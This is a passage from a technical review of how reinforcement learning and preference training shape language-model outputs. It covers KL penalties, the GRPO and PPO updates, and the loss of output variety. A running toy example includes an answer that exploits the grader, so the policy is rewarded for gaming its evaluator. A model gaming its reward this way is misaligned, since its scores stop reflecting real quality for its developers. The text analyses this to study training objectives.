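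The formula describes the best of all possible distributions, which a particular network may be unable to represent. It therefore does not show that a trained network carries out Bayesian inference, or even that it ends up near the posterior. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also mention that their account does not explain why, in experiments, average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

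In practice, training code may not optimise the stated objective. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over all possible texts, so programs estimate it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined two popular estimates. Both give the right value on average, but training depends on how the divergence changes with the model's parameters, and most ways of coding the estimates calculate that change incorrectly. Adding one of the estimates directly to the training loss has no effect on average, so this adds noise instead of a penalty. Subtracting the same estimate from the reward gives the correct result. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train R1, uses a different combination of estimate and placement, which is biased but trained stably.

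Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the different versions. The correct version produced models that did better on mathematics and on university-level science questions outside the training set. Two of the incorrect versions made training unstable or caused it to collapse. So a model whose developer reports using a KL penalty was not necessarily trained towards the target above. Some developers of reasoning models omit the penalty.

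### Forward and reverse KL

The derivation ended with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where the policy comes first and the target second. Researchers call this order reverse KL and the opposite order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, forward KL. Reverse KL averages over the model's outputs, so it is large when the model often produces something the target rarely does. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it is large when the model rarely produces something the target often does.

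Suppose the target gives two good answers, X and Y, 49% each and leaves 2% for junk. A model that could copy this distribution would have zero divergence in both directions. But suppose it has to choose between these two alternatives:

| Distribution | X | Y | Junk | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.58 |
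| Broad model | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Reverse KL favours the narrow model because it almost never produces junk, while forward KL favours the broad one because it keeps both good answers. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that these labels apply only when the model cannot match the target. A sufficiently flexible model trained to convergence reaches the target with either divergence.

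Likelihood training minimises forward KL because the training text provides samples from the distribution the model should match. RL has no samples from its target, $\pi^*$. As *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains, drawing them would require computing $Z$, a sum over every possible output, whereas sampling from the policy takes little compute. RL uses reverse KL largely because that is what developers can compute.

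Forward KL can preserve less of a model's earlier knowledge than reverse KL. Lambert describes a case in which a model has one cluster of outputs for old knowledge and another for a new task. Supervised fine-tuning on outside examples, which minimizes forward KL, has to give probability to all of those examples, and this can take probability from the old cluster. Reverse KL only requires high-reward outputs, so training can shift the new cluster without moving the old one.

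Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the fact that the objective involves two KL divergences. The penalty compares the policy with the reference model, and the fit compares it with the target. Reversing the penalty does not simply reverse the fit, because it also changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with the penalty $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ the optimum is:

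$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. For the four answers at $\beta = 0.1$, this target gives A 7.5%, B 6.0%, C 8.9% and D 77.6%. Its average reward is 0.90, the same as for the ordinary penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, where D had 22.1%. The forward penalty protects answers that the reference model produces often, so A and B keep more probability than under the ordinary penalty. But it barely penalizes making a rare answer 78 times as likely, and in this example the rare answer, D, exploits the grader.

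### Is the target too narrow, or the fit?

Models often give less varied outputs after reward training, and researchers disagree about the cause. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the objective's target distribution, arguing that under common settings even a perfectly trained model would produce a narrow range of outputs.

Part of their argument concerns outputs with different rewards. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and differ by 0.1 in reward, then at $\beta = 0.001$, a common value, the one with the higher reward becomes $e^{100}$ times as likely, a factor of more than $10^{43}$, which leaves no realistic variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the model cannot collapse, because every output keeps a probability above zero. That is correct only in a technical sense. At $\beta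 = 0.01$, the answers A, B and C all have probabilities above zero, but D still appears more than 999 times in 1,000.

The other part concerns outputs with equal rewards, which are normal when a program checks answers. The target keeps the reference model's ratios between these outputs, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model gives one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, the target does too. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a narrow target because the rarer solution never becomes as likely as the more common one. But this imbalance among correct answers comes from the reference model, and the target does not increase it.

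This matters because models trained with RLVR sometimes solve fewer problems than their base model when both get many attempts. The target cannot be responsible for that. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $a$, the target solves it with probability

$$\frac{a\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - a + a\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

which is larger than $a$ for any problem the reference model solves only some of the time. With $a = 1\%$ and $\beta = 0.5$ it is about 7%. A model that matched the target would do at least as well as the reference model on every problem at any number of attempts. If it does worse, the training failed to reach the target, or it was aimed at something else.

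GX-Chen and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. In all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, the model ended up giving only a single answer. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. Equal rewards should have preserved the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the collapse went well beyond what the target required, unless the base model hardly ever produced a 2.

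Dymetman uses an example small enough to compute exactly to show how fitting can cause collapse. A model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the answer is correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the starting model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each token based only on the previous one. It has no access to the first token when it chooses the last, so it can be reliably correct only by repeating itself. At $\beta = 0.2$ it gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it gave 97% to 000 alone, even though the target covered all nine correct sequences.

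Fitting the same restricted model by forward KL kept it closer to the target's variety, but it was then right only about 39% of the time. Someone who wanted correct answers might reasonably prefer the collapsed model. Dymetman also tried a model with enough memory to represent the target. It still collapsed when trained from the starting model under a weak penalty, but much less when trained from a solution found under a moderate penalty. This second result may be more relevant to language models, which are far more flexible than the restricted model. It suggests that the path training takes can cause collapse even when the model can represent the target.

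Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute collapse to reverse KL. In their experiments, models trained with a reverse-KL penalty solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. But models trained with no penalty also failed on some problems they could solve before, so the direction of the penalty cannot fully explain the failures. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty opposes it.

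Direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL have given conflicting results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward one for mathematics on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because the forward penalty kept entropy higher than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL clearly better, but its penalty compared the policy with an adjusted copy of itself instead of the original model. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the standard code for GRPO, which several of these studies use as a baseline, may also have been estimating forward KL instead of the reverse KL its designers intended.

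Whether the target is narrow therefore depends on the grader. A learned reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so with a small $\beta$ the target is narrow, and better training would make the model's outputs less varied. When a program gives every correct answer the same reward, the target is about as varied as the reference model's correct answers, and most of any further loss of variety must come from training.

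### Methods that match a whole distribution

Several research groups have tried to preserve variety by training a model towards an explicit distribution. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, present their method as matching the distribution of rewards instead of maximising reward. A small additional network estimates $\log Z$, and training then reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the formula for the target:

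$$\left(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)^2$$

If this is zero for every output, the policy equals $\pi^*$. FlowRL multiplies the reward by 15, which corresponds to $\beta = 1/15$ here. Zhu and colleagues report average improvements on six mathematics benchmarks of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, an older RL algorithm. They also report more varied solutions.

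Before the practical adjustments, FlowRL has the same target as ordinary RL with a KL penalty and also fits it by reverse KL. Its gains therefore cannot come simply from matching a distribution, since the ordinary objective does that too. They may come from the strength of the penalty, the new loss or the adjustments. One adjustment divides the log-probabilities by the answer's length to keep training stable. Taken literally, this changes the target, because the logarithm of an answer's probability relative to the reference model then grows in proportion to the answer's length.

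*Beyond Mode Collapse* avoids having to sample from the target distribution by working within a group of answers to the same prompt. It converts the rewards in the group into target shares, proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, and compares them with the shares the model gives to the same answers. Two correct answers in the group get equal target shares, even if one was much rarer under the reference model. The method can therefore make a rare correct answer more likely, but only after the model has produced it. It only loosely approximates forward KL because it minimises squared error for stability. Squared error stays small even when the model gives an answer almost no probability, whereas forward KL would become very large.

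Li and colleagues apply a penalty only on problems that the starting model nearly always solves, which they identify by sampling its answers before training. On these problems, the model trains with forward KL or with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure built from two KL divergences. On the rest, it trains on reward with no penalty. The forward-KL version amounts to likelihood training on the starting model's own correct answers, so the model keeps training on what it could already do. Using the starting model's own answers avoids the forgetting that Lambert describes. Li and colleagues report better results than GRPO for both single and repeated attempts, on mathematics and database queries, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Because the method changes both the direction of the penalty and the problems it applies to, these results do not show how much the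 direction contributes.

Another option is to change the target. *SAGE* (2026) reshapes the reference distribution to favour a wider range of solutions but keeps the usual form of penalty, and it also reports gains for single and repeated attempts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the output's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to reward, so the four answers would have 8%, 19%, 35% and 38%. *MaD-RL* (2026) can be used when designers know the proportions they want. It counts how often a model's answers fall into each category and rewards the model for getting closer to those proportions.

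GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards so that all answers above a chosen threshold become equally likely in the target. The method takes the good answer that the reference model finds most likely, $z$, as an anchor, and gives every other good answer a reward of:

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)$$

The extra reward exactly offsets the answer's rarity. When the task was to write 1 or 2, many runs with this change produced both numbers about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts with Qwen3-1.7B, the forward-penalty version of the method averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the untrained model. It also scored higher on a reward model not used in training. However, by a measure based on meaning, every trained model was less varied than the untrained model.

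With a threshold of 0.9 and $\beta = 0.1$, the method would treat both C and D as good answers. It would raise D's reward from 1.0 to 1.12 and its share of the target from 22% to 48%, equal to C's. The method relies on the grader's rewards to identify good answers, so an answer that exploits the grader would benefit as much as an unusual correct one.

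## How each update moves probability

The target describes the model that perfect training would produce. Actual training changes the model's parameters in many small steps, each based on a few of the model's own outputs. After the grader scores a batch of answers, the program compares each score with a baseline and adjusts the parameters to make answers that scored above the baseline more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

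### REINFORCE

To raise the average reward, the program needs its gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest. It cannot differentiate through the grader. But the average is a sum of probabilities times rewards, and only the probabilities depend on the parameters. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is itself an average over the model's own outputs, which a program can estimate by sampling:

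$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient, where $b$ is the baseline and $r(y) - b$ is the answer's advantage. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise but leaves the average gradient unchanged. The average stays the same because the probabilities sum to one, so the terms $\nabla \log \pi$ average to zero. Without a baseline, if every reward lies between 0.8 and 1, each update raises the probability of whichever answer the model sampled, and differences in quality show only over many samples. Lambert explains that one common baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

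The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and in the simplest methods every token gets the same advantage. An update on a correct answer therefore also raises the probability of any mistaken step it contains.

With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, wrong answers contribute nothing to the update. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss is then the same as in supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. These training data change as the model improves, unlike a fixed set of expert answers.

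### PPO limits the size of each step

Generating answers takes time, so programs often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. For each token, PPO maximises:

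$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

Here $A_t$ is the token's advantage, and clipping replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage adds nothing further to the update once its probability has risen by more than 20%, because the objective is flat there. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. In all other cases PPO takes an ordinary gradient step. PPO usually also trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which gives each token its own baseline.

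Clipping compares the model with the version that wrote the latest batch, not with the original, so the permitted changes compound. Ten increases of 20% multiply a probability by 6.2. The limit is also proportional, so a token at 50% can rise to 60% before clipping stops it, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Lambert warns that clipping can keep a model from learning rare but important tokens, such as a key step in a proof. A variant called CISPO addresses this by capping the weight that the ratio gives each token's update, so every token still contributes.

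### GRPO compares answers within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without PPO's second network. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

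| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so only a KL penalty, if there is one, still changes the model. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, but fewer than 1% of groups are all right or all wrong if it solves the problem half the time.

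Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. When one answer in eight is correct, the total push towards correct answers is 66% as large as when four are correct. Without the division, it would be 44% as large. Lambert reports that a variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division to correct this bias. He adds that the change has a drawback, since a hard problem with a single correct attempt may be the one most worth learning from.

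### Frequent answers get more reinforcement

The gradient is an average over samples, so an answer affects it in proportion to how often the model produces it. The four-answer example shows this if we give each answer one adjustable parameter $\theta_i$ and make its probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. The average change in each parameter is then:

$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\, \pi_i\, (r_i - \bar r)$$

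Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar r$ is the current average reward, 0.361. With $\eta = 1$, one average step gives:

| Answer | Probability before | Advantage | Change in parameter | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −0.161 | −0.097 | 56.6% |
| B | 30% | +0.139 | +0.042 | 32.5% |
| C | 9% | +0.539 | +0.049 | 9.8% |
| D | 1% | +0.639 | +0.006 | 1.05% |

D has the highest reward, but its parameter rises only about an eighth as much as C's because the model rarely produces it. Early training is therefore slow to pick up rare answers, whether they are excellent or exploit the grader.

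The same formula shows how training can depart from the target even when all the good answers earn equal reward. With the checker that passes only C and D, the target keeps their probabilities at nine to one. But C's parameter rises by 0.081 and D's by 0.009, so after one step the ratio is 9.7 to one. The ratio grows with each further step as long as wrong answers still have some probability. In a real network, answers share parameters, so an update on C also affects answers that resemble it, and the effect is less tidy.

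Researchers in machine translation raised a similar concern before RL became standard for language models. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen and colleagues found that some of the gains from RL came from making already likely words more likely, rather than from what the model learned from the reward.

### Why equally good answers do not stay equal

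If several answers are equally good and equally likely, the average update changes their probabilities equally, but each individual update depends on which answers the model samples. An answer that is sampled slightly more often by chance gains a little probability, and the model then samples it even more often.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, state a theorem about where this leads. Their setting has $K$ answers with a reward of 1 and one answer with a reward of 0. It rests on these assumptions:

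- The policy has one parameter per answer, as in the example above.
- Every update uses fresh samples from the current policy.
- The step size is sufficiently small.
- There is no KL penalty.
- Training continues indefinitely.

According to the theorem, the policy converges with probability 1 to a single good answer under REINFORCE without a baseline or under GRPO. The proof first shows that the bad answer's probability goes to zero. It then shows that a good answer with a larger parameter gets a larger average increase, and that random sampling keeps moving the parameters until one answer dominates. The final argument is that the odds against the leading answer shrink on average at every step and therefore go to zero.

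Let $u$ be the amount by which the leader's parameter gains on a rival's in one update. The final step of the printed proof infers that $e^{-u}$ averages less than 1 because $e^u$ averages more than 1. This does not follow, since both averages are above 1 if $u$ is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance. The claim that the policy settles permanently on one answer therefore needs a better argument, though there is other support for the tendency to narrow.

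Wang and colleagues independently reached a similar result for models that find paths through a graph. They begin from the point where the model has stopped making wrong moves. All remaining moves then earn the same reward, so the average push on each is zero, but individual updates still vary at random. They prove that, on average, these random changes never bring the policy closer to an equal split between the valid moves.

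They also trained a small one-layer network on a graph with 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, the network reached 100% accuracy on its training prompts, and its outputs then kept losing variety until a hundred samples for a prompt contained only one distinct path. Accuracy on new prompts fell as the variety disappeared.

The baseline affects how often the updates that cause narrowing occur. In both papers' versions of REINFORCE, a correct answer always triggers an update, even if the model is never wrong. Under GRPO, a group of eight correct answers triggers no update, so these updates become rarer as wrong answers disappear. The theorem doesn't give a rate of narrowing, and a training run of ordinary length may end with the model still far from giving only one answer.

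A KL penalty changes the end point. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a penalty converges, the good answers keep their starting proportions relative to one another, which agrees with the target. Wang and colleagues find that the penalty preserves variety but reduces accuracy somewhat, because it also keeps the probability of valid moves low if the starting model rarely made them. Neither result guarantees that a finite run will preserve variety. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments with two equally rewarded numbers, nearly every run collapsed to one number despite a penalty.

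The penalty can at best preserve the starting model's variety among good answers, so Dang and colleagues tried to improve the starting model. Most of the diversity loss they measured came from supervised fine-tuning, before any RL. As fine-tuning went on, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each school mathematics problem. Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of an early and a late version of the fine-tuned model equally and ran GRPO from the result. This run reached higher accuracy with less data than GRPO started from either version alone.

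### Performance and entropy

Entropy gives a single measure of this narrowing, although an update on reward does not always lower it. With one parameter per answer, a small update changes entropy by approximately:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\left(\log \pi(y),\, \Delta\theta_y\right)$$

When the more probable answers tend to get the larger increases, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the four-answer table, the most probable answer was a poor one, so the step lowered its probability and raised entropy from 0.93 to 0.96. When a model already does well at a task, its likely answers are mostly good, so updates make them more likely and lower entropy. *PEAR* (2025) summarises work by Cui and colleagues (2025), who found that updates on tokens with both high probability and high advantage systematically reduce entropy.

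Cui and colleagues describe the overall pattern as trading entropy for performance. A model whose entropy is already close to zero can improve little further this way.

This pattern in training runs does not show that lowering entropy improves performance. Sampling the four answers at a temperature of 0.5 also lowers entropy, but it cuts the average reward from 0.36 to 0.27 because it favours A. Lowering entropy improves performance only if entropy falls in the right places, which a single average does not show.

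*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", and at points where a model checks or corrects itself. Its method adds a limited bonus to the advantage of high-entropy tokens, which encourages longer reasoning. *PEAR* cites a finding that most of RLVR's benefit comes from a minority of high-entropy tokens. If so, losing entropy at those tokens does more harm than losing it in the routine text between them.

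*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. Models whose entropy collapsed more severely also had less reliable confidence in their answers.

### Training on the model's own samples forgets less

Although RL concentrates probability in this way, it damages a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that among the many policies that solve a new task, RL tends to find one close to the starting model in KL divergence. Lambert reports the paper's main result, which is that drift from the starting model predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 across several kinds of RL and supervised training. The paper measured drift only on prompts from the new task, so a developer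 can estimate forgetting without testing the old tasks.

RL differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain this. It trains on the model's own samples, and it also lowers the probability of answers that score below the baseline. Pari and colleagues separated these factors and found that training on the model's own samples accounted for the whole difference, while lowering the probability of low-scoring answers had no discernible effect. This fits Wang and colleagues' proof that the simplest form of RL is equivalent to supervised training on the model's own correct answers. The model already gives some probability to any answer it samples, so a small change is enough to make that answer common, whereas it may almost never produce an answer that a human wrote.

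Lambert also describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) on models that follow directions through city streets. The models trained on absolute directions such as "north" and were tested on relative ones such as "left". RL raised per-step test accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%, even though it improved accuracy on the training format.

The narrowing and the reduced forgetting both occur because RL trains on outputs sampled from the model. RL can only reinforce outputs the model already produces, which keeps the changes local. It also reinforces the most frequent good answers most, which narrows the choice among them. A model can lose nearly all its variety on a mathematics prompt and still translate as well as before.

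Collapsing onto one of the model's own answers is a much smaller change, measured by KL divergence, than moving to an outside answer. If training moves all the probability to an answer that the starting model gave 5% of the time, the KL divergence, with the trained model first, is $\log 20$, or about 3.0. If it moves all the probability to an outside answer with a starting probability of one in ten billion, the divergence is about 23.

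Pari and colleagues, however, put the starting model first, and in that order the divergence can become large when training abandons an answer. Suppose the starting model divides its probability equally between two correct answers. If training shifts the split to 99% and 1%, the divergence is 1.6. If the rarer answer falls to one in a million, the divergence is 6.2, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The advantage in forgetting that Pari and colleagues found applies to models compared at equal performance on the new task after finite training, whereas the collapse theorem concerns training without end. If their relation between drift and forgetting still holds at that extreme, a developer who runs RL until one answer remains would lose that advantage too.

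## Training on human preferences: variety, calibration and style

RLHF makes a model more likely to give answers that people prefer, but usually narrows the range of its answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B base model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and trained a reward model on about 64,000 human choices between summaries. They compared the fine-tuned model, the same model with best-of-16 selection, and a model trained further with PPO and a KL penalty.

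GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against reference summaries. Best-of-16 did best, followed by RLHF and then supervised fine-tuning. The order was the same for Reddit posts and for news articles, which were not in the training data. RLHF did best on a second task, following instructions. Its performance also held up much better than the supervised model's when the instructions had several linked steps, which the training instructions did not.

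To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. They counted distinct phrases and compared meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. They also made these measurements on a set with one summary of each post. The scores below are for their largest, 6.7-billion-parameter model from OPT, an older Meta family. Higher scores mean more variety.

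| Measure | Same post, supervised | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, supervised | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

RLHF removed most of the variety among summaries of the same post but little or none of the variety across posts. LLaMA and the four smaller OPT models lost some variety of meaning across posts. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF pulls a model towards one style whatever the prompt, but the effect was small and was absent in the largest OPT model.

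When Kirk and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1.0, stronger KL penalties gave less varied and generally worse summaries. The formula for the target does not readily explain this, because a stronger penalty moves the target closer to the supervised model, which should preserve variety. The result suggests that training did not reach the target. Their evidence on variety comes only from summarisation. Early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

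### Where newer models lose variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Its preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of reinforcement learning against a reward model. DPO trains on pairs made up of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and minimises:

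$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When $\pi$ is the target for RL with a KL penalty, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals the reward minus a constant, so DPO can use this quantity in place of a separate reward model. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

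The table shows how much variety of meaning each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL on checkable tasks | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL on the base model) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

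Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, caused most of the loss of variety in both Think and Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues link Think's heavy early loss to its training examples, which came from only two other models. Instruct started its supervised stage from the narrowed Think model and used examples from more sources, and it regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, because some models start out more varied than the data they should match.

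*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The variety of its poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF only with a supervised model, so their results don't measure any loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning.

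The narrowing affects content more than wording. On story prompts, Think's score for variety of phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model wrote several stories beginning "Without a goodbye", and in each one a woman named Elara had vanished and her side of the bed was cold. Such stories may still be better than a base model's. In Karouzos and colleagues' comparison, a language model acting as judge picked the Think and Instruct stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

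### Similar answers from different models

Switching to another model gives a user more variety only if the models differ, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that they often do not. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers reportedly formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. It also reports that, for 79% of prompts, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings.

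Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They found nearly the same similarity within each model, 0.805 on average, but interpreted it differently from the original study. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new metaphors for time and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 answers from the original study's models, the figures were 90.2% for a river and 3.3% for weaving. The answers contained one dominant idea and many rare ones. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

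The original study's baseline similarity of 0.11 came from answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to the same prompt are more similar than that even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for pairs of same-prompt answers with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but much less than the original baseline suggests.

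People also often compare time to a river, and without a usable set of human answers, neither study can show whether models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample from paid online workers but suspected that language models had written most of it. Preference training also may not be the cause of the similarity between finished models, because they may share pretraining text and fine-tuning examples.

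### Objective, data and format

The objective can narrow a model's outputs even when the preference data are perfect, because under a weak KL penalty a small difference in reward outweighs a large difference in starting probability. Zhang and colleagues argue that the data also contribute, through what they call typicality bias. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as:

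$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\epsilon$ is noise, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the target, and leaving out the noise, gives:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

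Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the base model produces one 15 times as often as the other. With unbiased rewards, the target would keep that ratio. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2 and the ratio becomes 225 to 1. The bias has the same effect as lowering the temperature on whole answers, and this effect gets stronger as the KL penalty gets weaker.

Zhang and colleagues tested for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer text may be more probable, so part of this effect could be a reasonable preference for clarity. The test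 used probabilities per token, so the estimates cannot be used directly in the formula for whole answers. Typicality bias in preference data also cannot explain the variety that Olmo and Tülu lost before their preference stages.

Chat format is a third possible cause. Assistants receive each message inside a template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Karouzos and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both cite *The Price of Format* (2025) as evidence that these templates reduce variety. This may be because the model has mostly seen polished assistant answers after those markers, so the markers alone prompt that style. Reasoning before answering, another part of a model's format, does not seem to be responsible. When Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without reasoning first, its variety stayed almost the same on nearly every task, although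 its accuracy on hard problems fell.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that the model tends to give the most typical reply to a request, which is a stock joke when the user asks for one joke and a varied set when the user asks for a distribution. The method raised diversity in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. With Tülu 3 after DPO, it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety on poems.

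Human raters also saw an improvement, scoring pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

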